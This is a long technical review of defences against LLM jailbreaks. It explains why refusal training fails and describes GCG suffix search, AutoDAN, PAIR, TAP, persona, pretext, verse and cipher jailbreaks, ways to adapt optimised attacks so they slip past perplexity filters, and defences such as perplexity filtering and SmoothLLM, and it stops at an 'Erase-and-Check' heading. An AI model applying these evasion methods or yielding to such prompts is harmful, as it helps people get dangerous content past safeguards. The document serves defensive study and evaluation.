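# Detecting human-written jailbreaks: why defences built against machine-optimised attacks miss them, and what has been tried instead

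## Machine-optimised and human-written jailbreaks

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build chatbots on these models, and before release they train the models to refuse certain requests, such as how to make a weapon or break into someone else's network. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers have been closing loopholes ever since, but new ones keep appearing.

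Because refusals fail, researchers also build detectors. A detector scores a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation and flags it if the score passes a chosen threshold. Many early detectors were built to catch one attack, published in July 2023, in which a computer search assembles a string of characters that breaks down a model's refusals. The string looks like gibberish, so a detector can look for gibberish. Jailbreaks written by hand mostly consist of normal sentences, so this kind of detector misses them.

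### Why refusal training fails

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to continue text from an enormous collection of web pages, code and other writing. At that point it will continue a dangerous text about as readily as a recipe. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. According to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Spokesman-Review in May 2026, they typically teach refusal by showing the system thousands of requests that it should not answer, from which it learns to recognise others. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse such requests, but does not guarantee that it will. The dangerous knowledge is still in the model, and a jailbreak changes the input until an answer becomes a more likely continuation than a refusal.

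*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the most widely used account of how this happens. It proposes two explanations, one of which is competing objectives. The model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make the first two conflict with the third. For example, GPT-4 refused to say which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, but it answered when the user also asked it to begin with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model complies with the request for a cheerful opening because that request is harmless in itself, and a refusal is then very unlikely to follow. In a variant of this attack, replacing the phrase of agreement with "Hello!" removed the effect.

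Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can read kinds of input on which it was never trained to refuse. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in English but answered it when it was written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The model had presumably learned Base64 from the web but seen no harmful requests written that way in safety training.

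Both explanations are hypotheses about training, and the support for them is indirect. Wei and colleagues based new attacks on each explanation, and the attacks worked on all 32 requests taken from the developers' own safety tests and on more than 96% of the requests they tried overall. They tested 2023 models, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the same explanations and tests whether techniques that a model resists one at a time succeed in combination. The explanations matter for every detector, because an attacker will use a cipher that the model can decode and the detector can't. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They doubted that larger models would solve the problem, since a larger model can process more kinds of input that safety training never covered.

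### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The trick of the agreeing opening is easy to automate, and Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, did so. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, leaves the harmful request as it stands and appends a suffix to it. A search then adjusts the suffix to make one thing as probable as possible, namely that the model's reply begins by agreeing and restating the request. Written as a quantity to minimise, the objective is

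loss(suffix) = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix),

where the probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Nothing in the formula mentions the rest of the answer. The bet is that a model which has begun to comply will carry on.

Because tokens are discrete, a suffix cannot be improved through small continuous adjustments, and trying every possible replacement at every position would take far too long. GCG therefore uses the model's gradients to estimate how the loss would change if a given token were swapped for another. At each step, the search lists the most promising swaps for every position in the suffix, draws a random batch from the list, runs the model on each candidate to get its true loss, and keeps the best. It repeats this hundreds of times. To get a suffix that works on many requests and many models, Zou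 and colleagues summed the losses over several requests and several models.

On Vicuna, a small open model, the attack elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Suffixes tuned on small open models also worked on commercial systems whose inner workings the attackers could not see, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. Small open models remain vulnerable. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) ran a short version of the search, with 150 steps, on 50 requests from each of two benchmarks. Against Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 44% of the requests from one benchmark and 54% from the other. Against Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 28% from each.

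The suffix comes out as gibberish because the loss rewards the agreeing opening and has no term for readability. An attacker who knows what a detector measures can change the loss. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this against several published detectors in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, adding a term to the GCG loss that penalises the feature each detector measures.

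### Jailbreaks that people write

The best-known human-written jailbreaks assign the model a persona, asking it to answer as a character who has no restrictions. The "Do Anything Now" or DAN prompts, which spread from Reddit in December 2022, are the standard example. Many of these jailbreaks are templates with a slot for any request. Other writers use a pretext, presenting the request as part of a story or simulation, or claiming a profession that would need the answer. In spring 2026 the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user said they were "pentesting" it, that is, testing its defences with a simulated attack. As The Spokesman-Review explains, closing that loophole could also stop companies from testing their own networks. A legitimate tester and an attacker may type the same request, and a detector that reads only the request cannot tell them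 apart.

Persuasion is similar to using a pretext. The writer offers reasons or figures, stresses how serious the situation is, or appeals to sympathy. Other people put the request into verse, translate it into a language that is rare in safety training, or write it in a cipher, which can be as simple as Morse code. Some spread the request over several messages, none of which is alarming by itself.

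Fixed jailbreak templates can become less effective over time. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions. The attacks included the three templates with the most votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. The most successful of the three, a role-play, got answers to 99% of the questions from Vicuna, 62% from GPT-4 and 100% from DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3 answered none of the questions when they were put in this template, but 39% when they were asked directly. Chu and colleagues think the Llama 3 models have probably learned to recognise such static prompts. If so, training against known templates works on those templates, but this is little evidence that it would work on new ones.

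### Optimised attacks that read like prose

Being optimised and looking strange are separate properties. GCG has both, but several attacks from late 2023 have only one.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack of the same name that starts from a hand-written DAN prompt. A language model rewrites the prompt into many variants. The search scores each variant with much the same loss as GCG, swaps sentences between the better ones, replaces words with near-synonyms from high-scoring variants, and repeats. On Vicuna, the original DAN prompt escaped refusal 34% of the time and the evolved versions 98%; on Llama 2, the figures were 2% and 61%. The text stays fluent. Its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, was between 37 and 54 when measured with GPT-2, compared with about 23 for the hand-written prompt and between 459 and 1,532 for GCG's prompts.

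PAIR, from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, uses no gradients. An attacker language model writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a judge's verdict, and then tries again. Its instructions steer it towards logical appeal, the endorsement of an authority, or role-play. With at most 90 queries per request, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna, 48% to GPT-4 and none to Claude 2. On the same benchmark, GCG used about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 56% of requests to Vicuna. TAP, from Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) in *Tree of Attacks*, extends PAIR. In each round, the attacker model writes several variations, an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and the best of the rest go forward to the next round. This raised the success rate on GPT-4 to 90%,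 from 60% for the best earlier method.

AutoDAN starts its search from a human-written template, and PAIR and TAP take their tactics from human writers, so the output of all three is hard to tell from a hand-written jailbreak. This is a reason to doubt any detector that does well on "optimised attacks" when GCG was the only one tested. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly observes that some optimised attacks leave highly artificial suffixes and others stay fairly fluent, while manual attacks often show no structural anomaly.

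A hand-made cipher is the opposite case. Nobody ran a search to find it, and anyone can see that it is odd.

| Attack family | Found by a search that scores candidates? | Visible trace in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | Yes, with gradients | Yes, a run of unrelated tokens |
| AutoDAN | Yes, with a genetic search | Hardly any; fluent prose |
| PAIR and TAP | Yes, with an attacker model | No; readable requests |
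| Persona and role-play templates | No | No, though a known template is recognisable |
| Pretexts and persuasion | No | No |
| Verse | No | An unusual style in ordinary words |
| Translation | No | None to a reader of the language |
| Ciphers and encodings | No | Yes, symbols or scrambled text |
| Requests spread over several messages | Usually not | No single message need look odd |

The last column describes what a human reader would notice, which only roughly matches what is hard for a language model to predict. For example, some ciphers replace each letter with an unusual symbol, and the result looks strange to a person but is so repetitive that a model predicts the next symbol quite well.

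### What experienced attackers use

The academic literature leans towards automated attacks, so it is a poor guide to practice. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better one, a collection of 28 jailbreaks assembled at Anthropic. Outside testers submitted 15 of them to Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding weaknesses. Another 5 came from expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) at organisations such as the British and American government AI safety institutes, and the other 8 had already appeared in papers or online. Nineteen of the 28 use ciphers, and the remaining nine rely on role-play, text that imitates the system's own instructions, and similar devices. In all 28, the attacker inserts a question into a fixed template, encoding it first if the method requires that, and needs no language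 model to do so.

Only two of the 28 jailbreaks depend on machine-optimised strings: GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for a prefix that gets past a classifier. Zhu and colleagues call Boundary Point Jailbreaking the strongest universal jailbreak against deployed safeguards at the time of writing. Most of the others do not defeat Anthropic's current production classifiers.

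The collection's compilers chose entries for variety, so it doesn't show how common each kind of attack is. Many of the entries targeted safeguards against biological weapons. Defences that work well on plain language push attackers towards ciphers, so attacks on a chatbot with weaker protection would probably use fewer ciphers and more simple pretexts.

Ciphers used to make a model's answers worse, because the model spent effort on decoding. Zhu and colleagues measured this loss with harmless biology questions. Under the 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. Larger models can decode ciphers that smaller ones can't, much as mismatched generalisation would predict, so an attacker gets a better answer from them with the same effort.

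### The poetry study

Rewriting a request as verse changes little, since the words are ordinary and there is nothing to decode. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each a short metaphorical scene ending in one explicit instruction. The poems covered weapons of mass destruction (8), cyberattacks (6), manipulation (3) and loss of control over AI systems (3). The researchers sent each poem once to every model tested. The paper lists 25 models from nine providers, though the newspaper account gives 31. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

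The twenty hand-written poems might have worked because motivated authors wrote good attacks, not because they were in verse. The researchers therefore took 1,200 harmful prompts from a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons and had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, turn each into verse in a single pass, with five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. They ran no search and revised no failed poems, so these jailbreaks are machine-written but not machine-optimised. The prose originals drew unsafe replies 8.08% of the time and the verse versions 43.07%. This is stronger evidence than the results from the hand-written poems, because every poem can be compared with its prose original.

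The effect varied widely between providers. Putting requests into verse raised the rate of unsafe replies from 9.90% to 72.04% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.86% to 65.76% for Google's, but only from 1.76% to 8.71% for OpenAI's and from 2.11% to 5.24% for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly safer in verse than in prose. "Universal" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, and some developers' training evidently does carry over to verse. It carried over less well to the hand-written poems. Claude Opus 4.1 gave unsafe replies to these 35% of the time, compared with 5.45% for the converted poems. The two sets contained different requests, so human skill may not explain the whole gap.

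Three language models decided by majority vote which replies were unsafe, and human annotators checked 600 of the replies. All three judges were also among the models tested, and the rubric counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe even if the reply contained little of use. Bisconti and colleagues regard their rates of unsafe replies as a lower bound. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that model judges tend to overstate harm, but such a bias would affect both prose and verse and could hardly produce a fivefold difference. A more important limit is that they tested models at the providers' default settings and did not examine separate filters. The study therefore shows that refusal training often misses harmful requests written in verse, but not whether a detector would also miss them.

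### How to score a detector

Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is the share of attacks it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

Researchers usually choose the threshold using a calibration set, a sample of harmless inputs. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of 200 harmless prompts. That is ten prompts, which is enough for a rough setting. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would need a larger sample, because 0.1% of 200 is less than one prompt.

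The choice of harmless inputs used to test a detector matters as much as their number. A detector that has learned to react to words like "bomb" may rarely flag everyday prompts but still flag a harmless question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. Zhang and colleagues report false positives on such prompts separately.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods but can mislead anyone deploying a detector. A service with millions of users needs a very low false-positive rate, and a detector with a high AUROC may still catch few attacks at that rate.

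An attack does harm only if it escapes the detector and also gets an answer from the model. Zhang and colleagues multiply the attack success rate by the share of attacks that the detector misses. For example, if an attack works half the time and the detector catches 40% of attempts, 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of attempts succeed undetected. This calculation assumes that the detector misses failed and successful attacks equally often, which may not be true.

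When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than hits. If a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks, a detector with a 40% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 40 attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless messages. Someone who reviews the flagged messages will find an attack in roughly one of every 250. Raising the detection rate to 95% hardly helps the reviewer, because the 95 hits are still mixed in with 9,999 false alarms. Keeping the detection rate at 40% but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alarms for the 40 hits.

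## Perplexity filters

GCG suffixes are gibberish, so a language model assigns them a very low probability, even if it is a small model that was not used in the attack. Perplexity measures this as one number per text, which is higher for less probable text. A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. The first filters against GCG appeared within about two months of the attack, and papers on jailbreak defences still use them for comparison.

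### Perplexity and a worked example

For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ],

where the sum runs over all the tokens and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the scoring model assigns to a token given everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product of the probabilities into a sum, dividing by n puts long and short texts on the same scale, and the exponential reverses the logarithm. A perplexity of 30 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as the roll of a fair 30-sided die.

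Suppose that someone types a harmful request of 20 ordinary tokens, with a perplexity of 30, and appends a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 20,000. Because the formula averages logarithms, the perplexity of the whole prompt is the geometric mean of the two figures:

√(30 × 20,000) ≈ 775.

A filter with a threshold of 1,000 lets this prompt through, although half of it is gibberish. The suffix alone has a perplexity of 20,000. This is the reason for computing perplexity in short windows.

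A 500-token role-play jailbreak written by a person in plain English might have a perplexity of 20. Any window within it would also score close to 20, perhaps somewhat more around an invented name. A score of 20 is lower than that of the bare request in the first example. A threshold low enough to flag the role-play would also flag much of what ordinary users type.

### Perplexity combined with length

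Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tested perplexity filtering on both machine-optimised and human-written jailbreaks. They computed perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. To produce the optimised attacks, they ran GCG on Vicuna with 67 harmful requests, which took 50 hours on one graphics processor and yielded 1,407 prompts. Some of these still ended in the row of exclamation marks from which the search starts. Alon and Kamfonas did not count them as attacks, because they do not jailbreak anything. The human-written set had only 79 jailbreaks, taken from a public collection of prompts that had supposedly worked on GPT-4.

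The roughly 175,000 harmless prompts came from seven datasets. Two thirds (116,862) were instructions from a chatbot training set. The rest were science and reasoning problems (24,926), questions about a passage of text (11,873 and 3,270), requests about Python code (10,000), messages people sent to GPT-4 (6,994) and plain multi-sentence passages (998). Attacks made up less than 1% of the mixture.

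Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all that counted as attacks scored above 200. The human-written jailbreaks had low scores that overlapped with those of the harmless prompts. A simple threshold also produced false positives, because some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were very short, such as single words or phrases from the middle of a conversation. Code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English also raised the score.

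Short texts score high because the model has little or no context for predicting the first few tokens, and in a three-word message those are the only tokens. In a longer message, the later tokens are easier to predict and bring the average down, so harmless prompts are rarely both long and high in perplexity. A GCG prompt is always fairly long because it contains a full request and a suffix. High perplexity is therefore much stronger evidence of a suffix in a fifty-token message than in a five-token one.

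Alon and Kamfonas accordingly trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and the number of tokens. They used LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees and can learn a rule of this kind from examples. Half of the attacks and 70% of the harmless prompts served as training data. They tuned the decision threshold on part of the remainder and tested the classifier on the rest. Their measure was the F2 score,

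F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

where R (recall) is the detection rate and P (precision) is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks. The score gives more weight to recall, because they wanted to favour finding real attacks over avoiding false alarms.

| Filter | F2 on all attacks | F2 without the human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
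| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

On the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 genuine GCG prompts and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. Alon and Kamfonas state this limit on the first page of their paper.

The detector misses human-written jailbreaks but still has an F2 score of 94.2%, because GCG prompts outnumbered human-written ones in the test set by more than fifteen to one. With 359 prompts of each kind and the same detection rates, the score would fall to about 55%.

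The published counts and scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged only about one of the roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. However, those prompts came from the same seven datasets as the training prompts, and Alon and Kamfonas would have preferred data closer to what people send to chatbots. All their GCG prompts also consisted of one request followed by one suffix, so the lengths that the classifier learned may not suit other suffix attacks.

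### Windows and single tokens

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) measured perplexity in windows of 10 tokens instead of across the whole prompt. Their filter flags a prompt if any window exceeds the threshold, so the ordinary text around a suffix cannot hide it by lowering the average. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) describes a variant in which the window slides along the prompt one token at a time and the filter uses the highest perplexity of any window.

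Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity in any window of text in AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests, so every request on the list passes. Their filter detects what an optimiser adds to a request, and it counts a harmful request in plain words as clean.

Across five open models, no GCG prompt passed the windowed filter, and at most 1% passed the whole-prompt filter. The whole-prompt filter probably did so well because the requests are short, so the 20-token suffix makes up a large part of each prompt.

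Both versions also flagged harmless prompts when Jain and colleagues ran them on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot quality. The whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of these on average and the windowed filter 8.9%, with a range from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the scoring model. An average over ten tokens varies more than an average over a whole prompt, and a single odd window, such as a line of code, is enough to trigger the windowed filter.

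Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, went down to single tokens. Their method gives each token a label cᵢ, which is 0 for normal text and 1 for part of an attack, and chooses the labels that minimise

−Σ [(1 − cᵢ) log p₀(xᵢ) + cᵢ log p₁(xᵢ)] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ.

Here p₀ is GPT-2's probability for the token in its context, and p₁ is the probability of drawing the token uniformly at random from all printable tokens, a crude model of what GCG produces. The first sum favours the label that makes each token more probable. The second adds a penalty of λ for every switch between labels. A single rare word in a normal sentence keeps the label 0 because relabelling it would gain too little to offset two switches, but a run of twenty unlikely tokens gains enough to be labelled 1. The last term is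 a prior on how common attack tokens are.

Hu and colleagues find the best labels in time proportional to the length of the prompt, and the smallest version of GPT-2 is enough for the scoring. They tested the method on 107 requests with a GCG suffix and 107 without one, and it classified all of them correctly. It marked 98% of the suffix tokens, and 89% of the tokens it marked belonged to a suffix. The clean prompts came from the same source as the attacked requests, and the published examples are plain harmful requests like those in AdvBench. The test therefore didn't measure how often the method would flag code, lists or foreign languages.

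Windows and token labels both help to find a patch of improbable text inside a normal prompt, but a fluent jailbreak has no such patch. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each has a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000 in a random draw. In the role-play with a perplexity of 20, a typical token has a probability of 1 in 20, which is 2,500 times higher. The best-scoring labelling therefore marks all 500 tokens as normal. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes adversarial prompts have high perplexity and may need revision if attackers start to generate them in another way.

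Perplexity filters have done poorly in tests on fluent attacks. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), a perplexity filter gave the strongest protection against GCG but failed completely against PAIR, which uses a language model to write its prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a related kind of attack, in which the malicious text sits in an email that the model retrieves. The filter worked extremely well on an attack that produces unreadable tokens and poorly on one that produces readable text. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy collected 3,000 records of fluent jailbreaks, and a perplexity filter detected none of them. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues ran a windowed filter on twelve attack families. It caught only 12% to 25% of attacks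 on average, at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

### Comparing attacks under one fluency limit

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) examines how well optimised attacks work when they must all stay within the same perplexity limit. Its threat model, which defines what an attacker may do, allows any single message that passes a fixed perplexity filter.

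They built the filter from word counts instead of a neural network. An n-gram model predicts a token from the n − 1 tokens before it, and theirs is a bigram model, which uses only one:

P(b | a) = (number of times that b follows a) / (number of times that a occurs).

The filter adds one to the count of each pair of adjacent tokens, so that a pair missing from the data does not get a probability of zero. The counts come from one trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, Reddit posts and scientific papers. Looking up a pair in a table takes very little computation, the score does not depend on which chatbot is under attack, and anyone can see which pairs raised the score. Models that used more than one preceding token separated attacks from normal text less well, because longer sequences are too rare for reliable counts.

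The filter computes the perplexity of each window of 8 tokens and rejects a prompt if any window reaches 38,276. Natural text stays below this limit 99.9% of the time. The limit is much higher than Alon and Kamfonas's 1,000, partly because the filter's model predicts each token badly from only the previous one, and partly because Boreiko and colleagues wanted to accept almost all normal prompts.

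They ran five attacks against ten open models with 300 harmful requests, using a system prompt with an instruction to be safe. They ran each attack once in its original form and once adapted to the filter. PRS uses random search to find a suffix that sits inside a hand-written template, and BEAST builds its suffix from tokens to which the target model assigns high probability.

| Attack | Success without the filter | Original attack with the filter | Adapted attack with the filter |
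|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints an average of 9% for the original GCG with the filter, but that is the sum of the ten models' rates. Their mean is about 1%.)

The filter stops the original versions of PRS and GCG almost entirely, consistent with the 2023 results. Once adapted to the filter, both regain most of their effectiveness and outperform PAIR, whose prompts were readable from the start. A defender who limits perplexity therefore still faces optimised attacks like these as well as human-like ones.

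Jain and colleagues were more hopeful. When they added a perplexity penalty to GCG, the attack became ineffective before it could reliably pass the windowed filter, and they suggested that the optimisers of the time could not both break the model and keep perplexity low. Boreiko and colleagues consider this a false sense of security. They tested an adapted PRS attack on Llama 2 7B with 50 requests, using a filter based on the model's own perplexity. The attack succeeded on 62% of the requests, compared with 90% without a filter, and needed about seven times as much computation. The filter therefore offers some protection against an attacker with limited computing power.

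On Llama 2 7B, adaptation reduced the median bigram perplexity of PRS from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit, but a reader would still find the adapted suffixes odd. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the limit so that only 95% of natural text passed, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on the same model, but a filter that strict would reject many more ordinary prompts. They did not test jailbreaks written entirely by people, so the comparison with human writers relies on PAIR, which uses human tactics, and on the low perplexity that Alon and Kamfonas measured for human-written prompts.

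*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) showed that an attacker who knows a perplexity filter is in place can lower a prompt's perplexity.

### What the filter is still good for

A perplexity filter needs little computation and helps detect one family of attacks. The version of GPT-2 that Hu and colleagues used needs less than a gigabyte of memory and no graphics processor, and a bigram table needs even less computation. Anyone can download the GCG code, and the filter works nearly every time against the many people who do so without adapting the attack.

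A flag from a perplexity filter is a poor reason to block a prompt outright. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one in ten harmless queries. They saw more value in passing flagged prompts to other defences, or using the flags as part of a wider effort to identify malicious users. A false alarm then requires some extra computation, and the user may never notice it.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. Boreiko and colleagues translated their harmful requests into other languages and ran them through the bigram filter, which had learned its counts from mainly English text. It rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 29% of the German versions and 68.7% of the Finnish ones, but none of the Chinese or Korean ones. The requests were equally harmful in every language, so the differences come from the filter's training text and how it splits words into tokens. Fluent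 English can also trigger false alarms, since technical documentation and specialist jargon may have high perplexity (*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, 2026).

How much a perplexity filter improves a service's security depends on the attacks the service faces. Most of the jailbreaks in the collection assembled at Anthropic use ciphers, and hardly any depend on machine-optimised strings. Alon and Kamfonas thought that perplexity might also catch ciphers and Base64, but they did not test this, and a repetitive cipher can be easy to predict. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a different statistic for encoded prompts, the average number of characters per token. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, has single tokens only for strings that were common in the text from which it was built. Encoded text therefore splits into more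 and shorter tokens than plain text, and a filter can count them without running a language model. Neither statistic helps with a role-play or a false pretext in plain English, because every word is common and only the meaning reveals the attack.

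## Defences that perturb, erase or rewrite the prompt

Unlike perplexity filters, which measure a prompt unchanged, another group of defences alters the prompt with typos, deletions or rewordings and then checks how a model or a filter responds. Researchers began to publish these defences in September 2023. An attack that depends on an exact string of characters should fail when the string changes, while an ordinary question keeps its meaning despite a typo. This approach does not require the attack to look odd, so it could in principle work on human-written jailbreaks. Two of the methods have mathematical guarantees, but only for attacks of a particular form.

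### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that GCG suffixes are brittle. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, but randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could bring both rates below 1%. GCG fits the suffix to the model token by token, and changing a single letter can turn one token into several different ones.

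A defender doesn't know where a suffix starts, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM perturbs the whole prompt. It works in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, typically about ten, and change a random q% of the characters in each. A "swap" replaces characters at scattered positions, a "patch" replaces one continuous run, and an "insert" adds new characters.
2. Send every copy to the model and collect the N answers.
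3. Label each answer as a jailbreak or not, and take a majority vote.
4. Return a random answer from the winning side.

SmoothLLM's final vote is, in effect, between refusing and answering. If most of the copies get a harmful answer, SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer. It does not use the labels to block anything, and often it couldn't. In the GCG tests, the labelling procedure only searched for stock refusal phrases, such as apologies, so it would have given a harmless recipe and bomb-making instructions the same label.

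### The success formula

Robey and colleagues calculate how often the vote defeats an attack if the suffix is "k-unstable". This means that the attack fails when k or more characters of the suffix change, and still works when fewer than k change. Let α be the probability that a single noisy copy fails to jailbreak the model. The copies are independent, so the number of failures follows the same distribution as the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin:

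P(defence succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where the sum runs from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

With ten copies, the attack must fail on at least five for the defence to succeed, because a tie counts in the defence's favour. If α is 0.8, the sum is 0.994, so the vote succeeds about 99% of the time. If α is 0.05, the sum is 0.00006, or roughly one success in 16,000 attempts. Voting amplifies the more likely outcome for a single copy. At α = 0.05, using one noisy copy without a vote would work better, because it would stop one attack in twenty.

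The value of α comes from counting. If the prompt has m characters, s of which belong to the suffix, and SmoothLLM swaps M characters at random positions, then

α = Σ [C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)] × r(i),

where the sum runs from i = k to the smaller of M and s. The bracket is the probability that exactly i of the M positions fall in the suffix. The factor r(i) is the probability that at least k of those i characters really change, since a random replacement occasionally equals the original. (The paper prints C(M, i) in place of C(s, i). This looks like a slip, because the terms in the bracket then no longer add up to 1 over all possible i.)

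For Llama 2, the average GCG prompt had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. At q = 10%, SmoothLLM changes 16 characters, and about nine of these land in the suffix. If eight changes are enough to break the suffix (k = 8), the probability α that one perturbed copy defeats the attack is about 0.79, and a vote over ten copies succeeds about 99% of the time. At q = 5%, SmoothLLM changes only eight characters, and all of them would have to land in the suffix, so α drops to about 0.01 and the vote almost never succeeds. The guarantee is therefore very sensitive to k, which the defender does not know for a new attack.

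Robey and colleagues describe k-instability as a simplifying assumption, and real suffixes are unlikely to have such a sharp cut-off. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM, but still models the attack as a request followed by a suffix.

### Typos in a role-play

A role-play written by a person has no separate suffix. If the whole prompt is counted as the suffix, k is probably larger than the number of characters SmoothLLM changes, which would put α close to zero. Changing 10% of the characters puts a typo in about two out of five five-letter words, and a capable model can usually still follow the story. The model then responds to the ten noisy copies much as it does to the original, so the vote gives the same result.

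The results for fluent attacks are better than this reasoning suggests. With ten copies and q = 5%, SmoothLLM lowered the success rate of PAIR, whose prompts are readable, from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5 and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. In the same test, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 58% to 1%. SmoothLLM thus stops some jailbreaks that its guarantee does not cover. One possible reason is that PAIR rewrites a prompt until a version works. That version may only just work, so a few typos are enough to make the model refuse. A template that has worked for many people with many different requests should depend less on its exact wording. This is a guess, since Robey and colleagues did not test jailbreaks written entirely by people.

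A version of GCG adapted to SmoothLLM was no stronger than the original. This is reassuring about suffix attacks, but someone who writes a role-play jailbreak doesn't need to adapt it to the defence.

SmoothLLM needs N answers for every message instead of one, and the typos make ordinary answers worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Vicuna's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.9% with patches of 5% and 20 copies. More typos would disrupt more attacks, but eventually the model can no longer read the question. Robey and colleagues found that at high values of q, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Some automatic judges count this reply as a successful jailbreak because it contains no refusal.

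### Erase-and-Check

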